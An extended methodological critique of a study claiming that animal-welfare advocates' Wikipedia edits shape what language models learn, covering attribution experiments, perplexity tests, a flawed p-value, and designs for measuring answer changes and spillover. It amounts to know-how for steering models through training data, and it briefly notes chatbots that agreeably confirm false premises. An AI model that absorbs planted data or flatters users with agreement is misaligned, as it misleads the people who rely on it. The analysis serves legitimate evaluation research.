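Brazilek belongs to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, the organisation where the research took place. Navas is an independent researcher. Gnauck's group, PAW, gave the team its editing records, so a member of the campaign helped to evaluate it. The authors write in their disclosures that the paper doesn't advocate for any particular editorial content, but they do recommend Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a "practical, low-cost intervention". These ties are a reason to look closely at choices that make a large effect more likely, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Other researchers can examine those choices because the fine-tuned models are on Hugging Face and the authors offer the queries and datasets on request.

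The paper replaces the names of companies and politicians with labels such as "Supermarket D". *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* names three of the edited articles, on McDonald's, the African Development Bank and the late US senator Dianne Feinstein.

The team wrote 80 target queries about animal welfare and 90 off-target queries about the same entities. Most of the published examples look more like search terms than questions. Only two of the ten target examples are full questions, and the others include "Restaurant F animal welfare" and "Supermarket E cage free eggs". The off-target examples include "Restaurant C franchise model", "Restaurant G sandwich menu" and "Restaurant F". None of the examples comes with an answer.

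### What the experiments found

For TrackStar, Brazilek and colleagues wanted to compare each edit with another section of the same article, such as the company's history or its store locations. Only 31 of the 115 pages had both a clearly separate welfare section and a control section of similar length. In some of the other articles, PAW's edit made up most of the text, and in others it was inserted into a passage on several subjects. The 31 pages yielded 36 pairs because a few had more than one welfare section. The team then used Llama 3.1 8B to score all 72 sections against every query.

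MAGIC requires a training run, so the team fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. They used 118 welfare sections from 108 pages and 118 random chunks of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles from 2016. They had dropped seven edits whose text was missing from the records. They trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. The model went through the 236 documents once, four at a time, in 59 training steps. The team repeated this with five random seeds, each giving a different training order, for both sets of queries.

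| Result | Target queries | Off-target queries |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar: edits among the top 5 documents | 68.0% | 51.7% (p = 0.53) |
| TrackStar: edits among the top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% (p = 0.77) |
| TrackStar: edits among the top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% (p = 0.23) |
| MAGIC: edits among the top 10, in each seed | 10 of 10 | 4 to 6 of 10 |
| MAGIC: mean score of edits minus mean score of controls | −0.0028 to −0.0039 | −0.0001 to −0.0006 |

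Half of the documents in each experiment were edits, so chance alone would give 50 per cent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from chance if there were no real difference. For the target queries, the p-value was below 0.0001 in every TrackStar comparison, and edits filled most of the top five places for 64 of the 80 queries. In the software's MAGIC scores, a more negative number means removing the document would increase the loss more.

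In the fine-tuning comparison, the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the controls, then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the controls | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy got better at the kind of text it had trained on and slightly worse at the other kind. The 32 per cent gain on welfare text reported in the abstract is the difference between the two fine-tuned models. The gain over the model before fine-tuning is 29 per cent. On control text, the corresponding gains are 29 and 26 per cent.

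### The case for the authors' reading

Each experiment makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. TrackStar only compares gradients, but its controls come from the same articles, so an article's popularity can't explain the result. MAGIC uses unrelated controls, but it estimates what would happen if a document were missing from training, which is the kind of causal question that matters to a campaign.

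The edits filled the top ten for welfare queries in all five runs. If all 236 documents had been equally likely to rank high, this would happen in about one run in 1,250. The edits filled only about half of the top ten for off-target queries, such as those about store numbers and sandwich menus. If the edits had ranked high simply because WikiText chunks are poor training material, they would have had more influence than the chunks on every query.

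Repeating the experiment with five different seeds was also a good decision. MAGIC's results apply to one particular trained model, but Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging them over many seeds estimates the general effect of training on the data. Five seeds are few for that purpose, but Brazilek and colleagues had seen in earlier work that results from a single seed could be misleading, and they report an individual edit only if it ranked high in at least three of the five.

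The sizes of the effects also fit together. If the effects of single documents add up, as MAGIC's straight-line approximation assumes, and the scores are in nats per token, then removing all 118 edits would raise the loss on target queries by between 0.33 and 0.46 more than removing all 118 controls would. The fine-tuning comparison made almost exactly this change. On welfare text, the loss of the model trained only on controls was higher than that of the model trained only on edits by:

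ln(12.4 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 0.39

One calculation concerns short queries and the other whole passages, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that both experiments detected a real effect of roughly the same size.

The authors also expect a model to associate a restaurant with the controversies in its Wikipedia article, so a chatbot built on that model should be more likely to mention them. In their view, even a small change in the model's predictions could matter because so many people use chatbots.

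### Whether other text about animal welfare would do as well

The MAGIC controls aren't about the same subject as the edits or, in most cases, the same company. A newspaper report on caged hens or an egg producer's page defending cages might have filled the top ten just as completely as PAW's edits did. The experiment included no such text, so it can't separate the effect of the campaign's edits from the effect of any text about animal welfare.

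Brazilek and colleagues chose unrelated controls because older versions of the same articles would mention the same companies and some of the same topics, "weakening the separation between conditions". But a real training corpus contains that overlapping text. A model trained without the egg paragraph would still train on the rest of the supermarket's article and on whatever newspapers wrote about the egg promise. Removing the overlap makes the effect of the edits look larger than the difference the volunteer's paragraph would make in practice.

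When a corpus already contains news reports and press releases about the same promise, a campaign's edits contribute only what they add to that coverage. If the model had no other text on the subject, the edits would have the effects of welfare text in general, whoever wrote it. The study lists controls that use animal welfare text by other writers as future work.

TrackStar's controls are better because they concern the same companies. However, they cover many subjects, while the 36 welfare sections all cover one. A welfare query about one chain can therefore match any of 36 sections on its subject. A query about a sandwich menu may have one relevant section or none, and the other controls, on finances and founders, match it no better than the welfare sections do. This difference could explain some of the gap between 68 and 52 per cent. A fairer test would use controls that all cover one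 other subject, such as store numbers, with off-target queries on that subject. If the store sections then filled about two thirds of the top places for store queries, the original result would reflect an ordinary match of subjects rather than a special property of PAW's edits.

The top five also consist mostly of sections about other companies. Most pages supplied a single welfare section, so a query about Supermarket D usually has at most one matching edit. The top five for a target query held 3.4 edits on average, so at least two of them usually concerned some other chain, politician or public body. The experiment counts these as successes. That makes sense for showing that the model groups texts about animal welfare together, but it provides little evidence about whether the paragraph on Supermarket D helps the model answer a question about that chain.

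MAGIC has the same limitation, because each run gave each document one score for a whole set of queries. So an edit about one restaurant could reach the top ten by making the phrase "cage-free eggs" easier to predict in queries about a dozen supermarkets.

### Queries without answers

If the examples are typical, the queries came without answers, so the model's loss could be measured only on the words of the query. This is a serious problem for the study's interpretation, because that loss can only test how well the model predicts the query. TrackStar's developers instead calculated a query's gradient from the tokens of the right answer, so a document scored well if it helped the model produce that answer.

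The off-target query "Restaurant F" and the target query "Restaurant F animal welfare" differ only in the phrase "animal welfare". Training on text that often uses this phrase will make it more predictable after a restaurant's name. The edits presumably use it often, while random chunks about warships and pop songs don't. Seven of the ten published target queries contain the phrase. If the loss was computed on the query's own words, much of the MAGIC result could come from the model learning to predict two common words, without learning what any restaurant had promised.

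The study probably measured loss on the queries themselves, judging by how its software, Bergson, works. Quirke and colleagues explain in Bergson's instructions that it reads a single column of text by default, though users can specify separate columns for a prompt and its completion. Their example query uses the same tokens as both the input and the text to predict, so it measures loss on the query itself. Brazilek and colleagues write of the model's "loss on a given query" and don't mention reference answers, but they could have added answers without describing them, or had the model generate some. Their configuration files would show whether they did.

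A simple fix would be to measure the model's loss only on the answer to a question. For "What is Supermarket A's policy on eggs?", the answer could be "It promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027". Measuring the loss on a second answer with the wrong year would show whether the model had learned the date or only the general subject. If an edit lowered the loss on both answers equally, the model would have learned to expect talk of eggs and dates, but not the fact itself.

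### Whether the test text was new to the model

According to the abstract, training on the edits lowered perplexity on "held-out" welfare text, meaning text kept out of training to test what a model learned in general. But the methods section doesn't mention holding any text out. The team trained one model on the 118 welfare sections and the other on the 118 controls, then "measured how well each model predicted both text sets". Read literally, this means they tested each model on its own training text.

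A model almost always gets better at predicting passages it has just trained on. If a passage contains an unusual name, training on it makes that name more likely in that sentence, even if the model learns nothing it can use elsewhere. The perplexity of 8.4 would then reflect both general learning about the subject and memory of the individual passages, and a reader can't separate the two using what the paper reports.

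The 118 chunks of WikiText-103 are random, so they have no common subject. Training on them still lowered perplexity on control text from 15.5 to 11.4, a drop of 26 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for welfare text. Part of the drop on control text may come from memory of the chunks. Part may come from WikiText's odd format, which puts spaces before punctuation marks and extra symbols inside hyphenated words. A model can learn these patterns quickly, and the gain would carry over to any other WikiText chunk. Since perplexity can fall nearly as much without a shared subject, the drop on welfare text isn't good evidence that the model learned about animal welfare.

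To separate memory from learning, the researchers could train on four fifths of the edits and test on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every edit had been in the test group once. They should keep all sections from one page in the same group, because the 118 sections come from only 108 pages and neighbouring sections may repeat the same facts. A further test on newspaper reports of the same promises would show whether the model had learned facts or PAW's style. All of this would take little compute, because the model has only 1 billion parameters and there is so little text.

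### The claim of no effect on other queries

In the MAGIC runs, the edits also had more influence than the controls on off-target queries, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five seeds. This difference was 6 to 30 times smaller than the one for target queries. These results support the claim that the edits' influence is concentrated on their subject, but they contradict the paper's statement that there was no effect elsewhere.

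If the effects of the 118 edits add up, a difference of 0.0001 to 0.0006 per document comes to between 0.01 and 0.07. Removing all the edits would then raise perplexity on the off-target queries by about 1 to 7 per cent more than removing all the controls. The most likely cause is that the edits often name the companies in the queries and the WikiText chunks seldom do, so training on the edits makes the names easier to predict. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to the phrase "Olive Garden" without changing what it says about the restaurant's menu. But the top-ten ranking did not detect this small effect, so a ranking at chance level doesn't prove that nothing changed.

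TrackStar's off-target figures also do not rule out an effect. The p-value of 0.53 means only that chance could easily produce 51.7 per cent. The t-test that Brazilek and colleagues report implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 57 per cent. The upper end is 7 points above chance, more than a third of the 18 points found for target queries. The figures for the top fifteen are more precise, with an interval of about 45 to 51 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for target queries. So the ranking depends strongly on the subject of the query. But Brazilek and colleagues set no margin in advance for what would count as negligible and ran no equivalence test.

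A share of 50 per cent, or chance, means that the edits had about as much influence on off-target queries as the controls did, but both may still have had some. For TrackStar, the controls were sections about company histories, finances and stores, which were also the subjects of many off-target queries. One might have expected these sections to have much more influence than the edits, so the equal share is at least a little surprising. It may only mean that the controls were too varied to match the queries well.

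In the fine-tuning comparison, training on the edits also raised perplexity on unrelated control text from 15.5 to 16.1, or about 4 per cent. The authors call this "essentially unchanged", which seems reasonable for text as unusual as WikiText. But neither set of passages contained ordinary text about the same companies on other subjects, such as their menus or founders, so the comparison can't detect spillover that would affect a shopper who asks how many stores a chain has.

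### The p-value in the validation

In each of the ten runs, Brazilek and colleagues checked MAGIC's scores by retraining the model five times, leaving out a different subset of the data each time. The Spearman (rank) correlation between predicted and actual losses was 1.00 in every run, and they report a p-value below 10⁻²³.

That p-value is impossible if they ranked only five subsets. Five items can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and only one matches the predicted order perfectly. A random order would therefore match it with probability 1/120, or about 0.008, the value that the statistical table *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation* lists for five items. A two-sided test also counts the exactly reversed order, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017.

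The error probably comes from the default formula in SciPy, a widely used software library for scientific computing. It converts the correlation ρ of n pairs into another number, t, and then looks up the probability of t:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ ((1 + ρ) × (1 − ρ)))

When ρ is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. A rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place can replace the zero with a tiny number, making t larger than 100 million. The tutorial *Spearman correlation in SciPy* shows a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ for five pairs in perfect order. That value fits the study's figure and depends only on how the computer rounds. According to SciPy's documentation, p-values calculated this way are accurate only for samples of more than 500. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* shows how to calculate an exact p-value for small samples by going through every possible order, as in the calculation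 above.

The mistake does little to weaken the main results. Ten perfect orderings out of ten would be very unlikely if MAGIC's scores were worthless, even allowing for the documents the runs shared. The scores therefore probably predict how the loss changes in these particular fine-tuning runs. They did so even though the training setup wasn't ideal for MAGIC. The method needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, a page of the software's documentation, lists larger batches among the ways to achieve this. The study used batches of four documents, compared with 64 in Quirke and colleagues' own test.

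Still, a check with five subsets is coarse. If the subsets differed a lot in how many welfare sections they contained, even a rough method might rank them correctly. Quirke and colleagues retrained their model 400 times, which allowed them to distinguish a correlation of 0.98 from a perfect one. This kind of check also cannot show whether the queries and controls were well chosen, because it only compares MAGIC's predictions with the losses they were meant to predict.

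### Which edits ranked highest

One edit reached MAGIC's top ten for target queries in four of the five seeds. It added a section to the article on Olive Garden, an American restaurant chain, about its parent company's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's later complaint that progress was slow. Other edits reached the top ten in three seeds:

- Feinstein's record on a state ballot measure about the confinement of farm animals and on a federal farm bill
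- a review of pig farming by New Zealand's animal welfare advisory committee
- activists' criticism of the African Development Bank for financing intensive animal farming
- the promise of New World, a New Zealand supermarket chain, to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027

The lowest-ranked edits were mostly to articles on individual politicians and added a short statement of the person's position. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that concrete, dated detail makes an edit influential, because the high-ranking edits name specific commitments, organisations, policies and years. Scorecard ratings, in which a campaign group grades a politician or company, did not consistently rank near the top.

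Some edits seem to have had consistently more influence than others. If all 118 had been equally likely to reach the top ten, and the seeds were independent, fewer than one edit on average would have reached it in at least three of the five seeds, but at least five did. However, the researchers proposed level of detail as the explanation only after they had seen the ranking. They didn't rate every edit for detail beforehand, or report whether the detailed ones were simply longer. A longer passage gives the model more tokens to learn from, and a section with a promise, a deadline and a complaint is bound to be longer than a single line on how a senator voted.

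The wording of the queries may also matter. Many of them concern restaurants and supermarkets, so an edit about a restaurant's eggs shares more words with the average query than an edit about a politician does. A set of queries about voting records might have produced a different top ten. To test the study's advice, a researcher could write the same fact in two passages of equal length, one with names and dates and one without, and train separate models on them. Even without that test, the advice is sensible because a dated promise from a reliable source gives readers and other editors something they can check.

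### Whether any released model had seen the edits

None of the experiments tested whether PAW's edits had reached a model through pretraining. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the edits. They ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B as Meta had released it, but TrackStar's scores don't depend on whether the model ever trained on the sections. The results would look much the same if no developer had ever copied the edits.

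Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless write that the influence is already "baked into" the models people use, naming GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They argue that these models trained on Wikipedia, including the pages that PAW edited. However, a model may have trained on a page as it was before the edit. The paper doesn't date the edits, so nobody can tell which of the 125 came before a given model's training cutoff.

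The limited evidence about the dates counts against the claim for at least one named model. OpenAI says the original GPT-4 had little training text from after September 2021. The Feinstein edit mentions the farm bill planned for 2023, so it is very unlikely to have been in the training text. Later versions of GPT-4 had later cutoffs, and "Claude" and "Gemini" each cover many models over several years, so the claim about them is too vague to check. Both Llama models in the study have a cutoff of December 2023, so their training text could include edits from before then but none from 2024 or later.

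Wikipedia's public record of every revision contains the information needed to settle this. Anyone with the list of edited pages could find the day each edit appeared and how long it stayed. These dates would also make a much better experiment possible. One reader of the authors' summary suggested finding a model whose training text contained about half of the edits, then testing it on the claims in all of them. Another proposed comparing claims that are on Wikipedia with similar claims that aren't. The other public replies have dealt more with Wikipedia's rules than with the experiments.

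### From prediction to answers

In their abstract, Brazilek and colleagues ask whether volunteers can shape "how AI systems discuss animal welfare" by editing Wikipedia, and answer, "We show that they can". This claim is too strong, because no model in the study discussed animal welfare. They acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot says in conversation, and call this important future work.

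The firmest finding is that fine-tuning a small model on PAW's edits makes it better at predicting text about animal welfare, and that this effect is much larger than any effect on the off-target queries. This held in every training order the team tried. The improvement is unsurprising, because a model normally gets better at whatever it trains on, and the edits made up half of the training text. The finding shows that the edits contain something a model can learn. It doesn't show whether a model would still learn it from a few exposures among trillions of other tokens, or whether the model is learning facts, such as one about a supermarket, or just the vocabulary of animal welfare.

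A researcher could already use the fine-tuned models to test a small part of this. They could ask the model trained on the edits and the model trained on the controls the same question about New World's eggs a few hundred times each, and count how often the answers mention the promise for 2027. They could do the same for the number of stores. A clear difference would apply only to fine-tuning, but it would be the first evidence from this campaign about what a model says.

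## Measuring a change in answers, and no change elsewhere

How often a chatbot mentions the egg promise depends on what researchers ask it, how many times they ask, and what they count as a mention. They should decide all three before collecting answers. They also need a way to show that answers on other subjects stayed the same, which usually takes more data than showing a change.

### Writing the questions

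A chatbot's answer might include the promise when a shopper asks about the chain's "egg policy" but omit it when the shopper asks whether the eggs come from caged hens. Researchers who test only one wording can't tell whether a different answer reflects a change in the model's information or a quirk of that wording. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of each question to test whether further training had changed a model's tendencies, such as its acceptance of human oversight. Answers to the six versions tend to be similar, so he counted them as one independent observation instead of six.

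Researchers may also word questions differently from ordinary users. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from requests in real chatbot conversations, replacing the issue in each request with a blank to make 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". They combined these with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, to produce 2.49 million prompts. Their experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt. A test of Wikipedia edits could put edited and unedited companies into the same templates, so that wording couldn't explain a difference between them. It would need new templates, because IssueBench covers requests for help with writing and most shoppers want information.

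The question shouldn't give away what it is meant to test. "What has the chain promised about eggs?" tests whether the chatbot knows about the promise. "Describe the chain to someone who has just moved here" doesn't mention animals, so it tests whether the chatbot brings them up. "Which supermarkets have promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens?" names no company, so it tests whether the chatbot can name the chain when given the promise. "Has the chain promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027?" is a poor question, because a chatbot that tends to agree will say yes whether or not it knows. Researchers who use it should also ask it with a wrong year, to see whether the chatbot still says yes.

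Repeating each question shows how much answers vary by chance. Kaplan collects two sets of answers from an unchanged model and compares them. Any difference between the sets is noise, and a later difference of the same size could be noise too. He cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a model's answers differed from its previous ones 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time.

A model's settings can also hide a change. Live search has to be off if the test is about training. Many current models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Kaplan found that this can hide the effects of training. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same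 model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. His experiment concerned harmful tendencies, not facts about companies, but running a test in both settings takes little extra work.

### Turning answers into data

A person or another language model has to label each answer, with separate scores for facts stated, unprompted mentions and stance.

To score facts, researchers can split the volunteer's paragraph into claims: the chain made a promise, the deadline is 2027, and an organisation has criticised slow progress. For each claim, a coder marks whether the answer supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, used this method on paragraph-length answers and also had coders highlight the sentence that justified each label. Four coders labelled the same 186 pairs of passages and claims. Their agreement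 was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rosati and colleagues call this good, but it is slightly below 0.667, which Krippendorff considered the minimum for tentative conclusions. Coders may disagree about whether an answer such as "the chain is moving away from caged eggs" states a promise, so the rules have to specify whether it counts.

Unprompted mentions are easier to score than stance. The coder records whether an answer brings up the treatment of animals when the question doesn't mention them, and perhaps in which sentence. To score stance, Röttger and colleagues used a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Two of them labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on only 14. They then tried 13 language models as graders, each with eight sets of instructions, and compared the results with the hand labels.

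The best grader, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines how many of a grader's labels are right with how many true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the labels.) The score rose to 0.88 when Röttger and colleagues merged the "only" and "mostly" labels. The grader made most of its mistakes between those two labels and almost never confused pro with con. A Wikipedia edit is most likely to add one criticism to an otherwise friendly description, which moves the answer from "only pro" to "mostly pro", so a test of edits would need more checking by hand.

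Any effect on stance may also be small. Röttger and colleagues compared eight models from four developers and found nearly the same stances on almost every issue. If differences between whole training corpora change stance so little, 125 edits probably won't change it much.

Coders should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the company's article was edited. To blind them, researchers can shuffle the answers and replace company names with placeholders. Kaplan argues that a grader's consistent biases cancel out when the same grader scores answers from before and after a change, unless the change affects only things the grader can't detect. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model being tested, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better grader would have.

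A grader's biases don't always cancel. Suppose a grader recognises "cage-free" but misses "barn-laid", and the edits lead a model to use the first term instead of the second. The grader would count more mentions of animal welfare even though only the vocabulary had changed.

### Measures from research on model editing

Researchers in model editing change a single fact in a finished model, for instance by adjusting its parameters until it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then need to know whether the change worked and whether it damaged anything else. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, describe the three usual measures:

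- efficacy: how often the model gives the new fact when asked for it
- generalisation: how often it does so when the question is reworded
- locality, also called specificity: how often answers about unrelated facts stay the same

A model may already know the egg promise from newspapers, so a test of Wikipedia edits should use differences in place of simple rates:

efficacy = share of answers stating the fact with the edits − share without them

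Generalisation is the same difference on rewordings. For locality, researchers have to allow for the rate at which an unchanged model disagrees with itself.

Cohen and colleagues argue that these measures leave out ripple effects, the other facts that should change along with the edited one. They propose six tests, shown here with examples about the supermarket.

| Test | What the model should do | Example |
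|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Update facts that follow from the new one | The chain doesn't plan to sell eggs from caged hens in 2028 |
| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with facts about its object | Where the organisation that criticised the chain is based |
| Compositionality II | Reach the new fact from another subject | What the owner of a certain store brand has promised about eggs |
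| Subject aliasing | Give the new fact under the company's other names | The promise, when the question uses the chain's nickname |
| Preservation | Keep other items of the same kind | The chain's earlier promise about pigs |
| Relation specificity | Keep unrelated facts about the company | The chain's founding year |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on several models, using only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy over the six tests ranged from 39 to 71 per cent in the paper's tables, though its text gives 38 to 66. Accuracy was high for aliases, at 86.8 per cent or more.

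Relation specificity was much worse. After the editing method ROME changed a fact about a well-known subject in LLaMA, the model correctly answered only 20.6 per cent of questions about that subject's unrelated facts. The figure was 78.0 per cent when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. Live search does roughly the same thing, so a Wikipedia edit that reaches a chatbot through search may disturb fewer other answers.

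Most of these tests check only the next few words after a prompt. Rosati and colleagues asked edited models to write whole paragraphs and found little or no correlation between scores for the paragraphs and scores on the short tests. With Llama 2, ROME raised ratings for consistency with the edited fact from 2.2 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for consistency with other facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9, a drop that a check for the edited answer alone would have missed.

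These numbers shouldn't be applied to Wikipedia edits. Model-editing methods force a fact into a model directly, while a paragraph in a training corpus has a far weaker effect on what the model learns about that fact and related ones.

### Which nearby answers should change

Some changes in nearby answers are correct. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns about a new Beyoncé album. The model should change its answer on how many albums she has released, but not on where she was born. It should probably change its answer on how many songs she has written, but it's unclear to what, and it's unclear whether it should change its answer on whether she has written a country album. The right response also depends on what the model already believes. If it believes that supermarkets usually break such promises, learning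 that the chain has made one gives it little reason to describe the chain as humane.

Researchers can deal with this by sorting every question before the test into answers that should change, answers that should stay the same, and answers where reasonable people could disagree. A change is legitimate if a careful reader of the edited article would make it too. Spillover is a change that the edit gives no reason for. The questions can then form a ladder that leads away from the edit:

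| Distance from the edit | Question | Legitimate change | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What has the chain promised about eggs? | States the promise | None |
| Very near | How do the chain's suppliers keep their hens? | Mentions the promise | Names the wrong suppliers |
| Near | What does the chain require of its meat suppliers? | Unclear | Invents a promise about meat |
| Middle | Does the chain have a good environmental record? | Unclear | Gives 2027 as its climate deadline |
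| Open | What is the chain like? | Mentions the promise or criticism | Calls its prices high |
| Far | How many stores does the chain have? | None | Gives a different number |
| Farthest | When was the chain founded? | None | Gives a different year |
| Unedited chain | What has this other chain promised about eggs? | None | Attributes the first chain's promise to it |

The unedited chain should be of the same kind as the edited one and about as well known. If answers about both chains change equally, the cause is probably something other than the edit, such as a newer model with more news in its training text. But the edit could still be the cause if the model confuses the two chains, so researchers should check what the new answers contain.

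The off-target examples that Brazilek and colleagues published include no questions about suppliers or environmental records, where spillover is more likely.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, show why those rungs matter. They studied unlearning, in which researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and used Wikipedia to find subjects at increasing distances from the removed one. They define the ripple effect at each distance as an average:

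ripple(x) = average of (score before − score after) over all subjects at distance x

One study tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 with almost 353,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell most on questions close to the material being unlearned and, for nearly all the methods, fell less on more distant ones. Earlier evaluations had tested the same methods on the target material and on general knowledge, and reported very little damage. A test of Wikipedia edits that asks only about eggs and founding years could likewise miss changes in answers to closely related questions.

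Their software ranks subjects by how similar their Wikipedia articles are, which could save a lot of work in building a ladder. But the neighbours it lists for Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album of the same name and the colour orange, so a person would still have to check the list.

### How far a narrow change can spread

Experiments on small amounts of training text suggest what spillover might look like. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming and measure it as:

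priming = average over related prompts of (probability of the word after training ÷ probability before)

The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries. Priming appeared after the model had seen a text as few as three times, but each batch contained only eight texts, so the model saw far less other material than it would in pretraining.

Surprising text caused the most priming. The key word tended to spread to other contexts if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand, and seldom did otherwise. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern with numbers. After learning a false fact about mammals that included the number 79, a model also gave 79 as their running speed. Ordinary facts spread much less. A corporate promise about eggs is fairly ordinary, so it will probably cause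 little priming, but the ladder should include other questions about deadlines in case "2027" turns up in the answers.

Fine-tuning a model on one topic can shift the attitudes it expresses on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, most of them factually defensible. Training on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics shifted the model in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. On eight open questions asking for opinions of various groups of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

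One of their datasets, which resembles an advocacy campaign, contained marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the writers chose which claims to emphasise. A model trained on this copy was less likely to challenge dangerous false beliefs, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. PAW's edits are also true statements chosen for a theme, so a test should include questions well outside animal welfare, such as those on diet, farming policy and business ethics.

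Graham and colleagues trained the model four times on each small dataset, which is much more exposure than a few hundred sentences would get in a pretraining corpus. The effect persisted when they mixed in generic data, but that still isn't pretraining. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives another reason to expect less spread from Wikipedia. In its experiments, behaviour spread less when the training context was further from the model's default persona, the character it adopts unless told otherwise. Encyclopedia prose is probably further from a chatbot's usual voice than question-and-answer pairs are, though the experiments don't settle whether this difference reduces spread.

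Two of Graham and colleagues' controls would suit a study of Wikipedia edits. The first was to ask about neutral matters, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Those answers barely changed, so the training hadn't disturbed every answer. The second was to train a model on balanced economics answers, which also moved it to the right of the original. A researcher who compared a model trained on slanted edits only with the original would blame the slant for a shift that any text on the subject might cause.

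### Why a high p-value doesn't show that nothing changed

Suppose 2 of 20 descriptions of the supermarket mention animal welfare without the edits and 5 of 20 do with them. The p-value is about 0.41, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the mention rate rose by 15 percentage points, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 38, so the test was too small to rule out a large effect.

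An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. Researchers choose a margin, such as 5 points, before they collect data, and assume that the true difference is at least that large. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a rise of 5 points or more and one against a fall of 5 points or more. If both give p-values below 0.05, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90 per cent because each test allows a 5 per cent risk of error.

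We can apply this to the TrackStar result of Brazilek and colleagues for off-target queries, a share of 51.7 per cent with a p-value of 0.528. With 90 queries, that p-value corresponds to a t-value of about 0.63, which gives the standard error:

standard error ≈ (51.7 − 50) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 2.7 points

90% interval ≈ 51.7 ± 1.66 × 2.7 ≈ 47% to 56%

A margin of 5 points allows values from 45 to 55 per cent. The interval extends past 55, so the result fails. A margin of 9 points allows 41 to 59 per cent, and the result passes. Choosing 9 points after seeing the data would be unfair, even though it might seem reasonable because it is half of the 18-point excess that the study found for target queries. Even if the true share were exactly 50 per cent, the study would have needed about 220 queries to have an 80 per cent chance of passing at 5 points.

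The real interval is probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats queries about the same company as independent.

The margin in a test of a chatbot's answers should reflect what would matter to a shopper. If a model gives the right store count 90 per cent of the time, a fall to 87 per cent might be the largest that researchers would accept. If they set the margin at 3 points and the models do not truly differ, they would need about 1,700 independent answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

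Each rung of the ladder needs its own test, because a combined score can hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven tendencies, although the overall score didn't change. Researchers can claim there was no spillover anywhere only if every off-target rung passes its test. If they are instead looking for changes on many rungs, they should correct their p-values, because some changes will appear by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, can make this correction.

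### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model without the edits mentions animal welfare in 30 per cent of its answers, and researchers want to detect a rise to 40 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding it, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The number of independent answers they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

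Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 356, so 355 is a reasonable estimate. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take almost four times as many.

Answers about the same company aren't independent. If the model knows about one chain's egg promise, it will mention it in many answers, and if it doesn't, repeating the question won't help much. A correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same company raises the number of answers needed by a factor of:

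1 + (answers per company − 1) × 0.3

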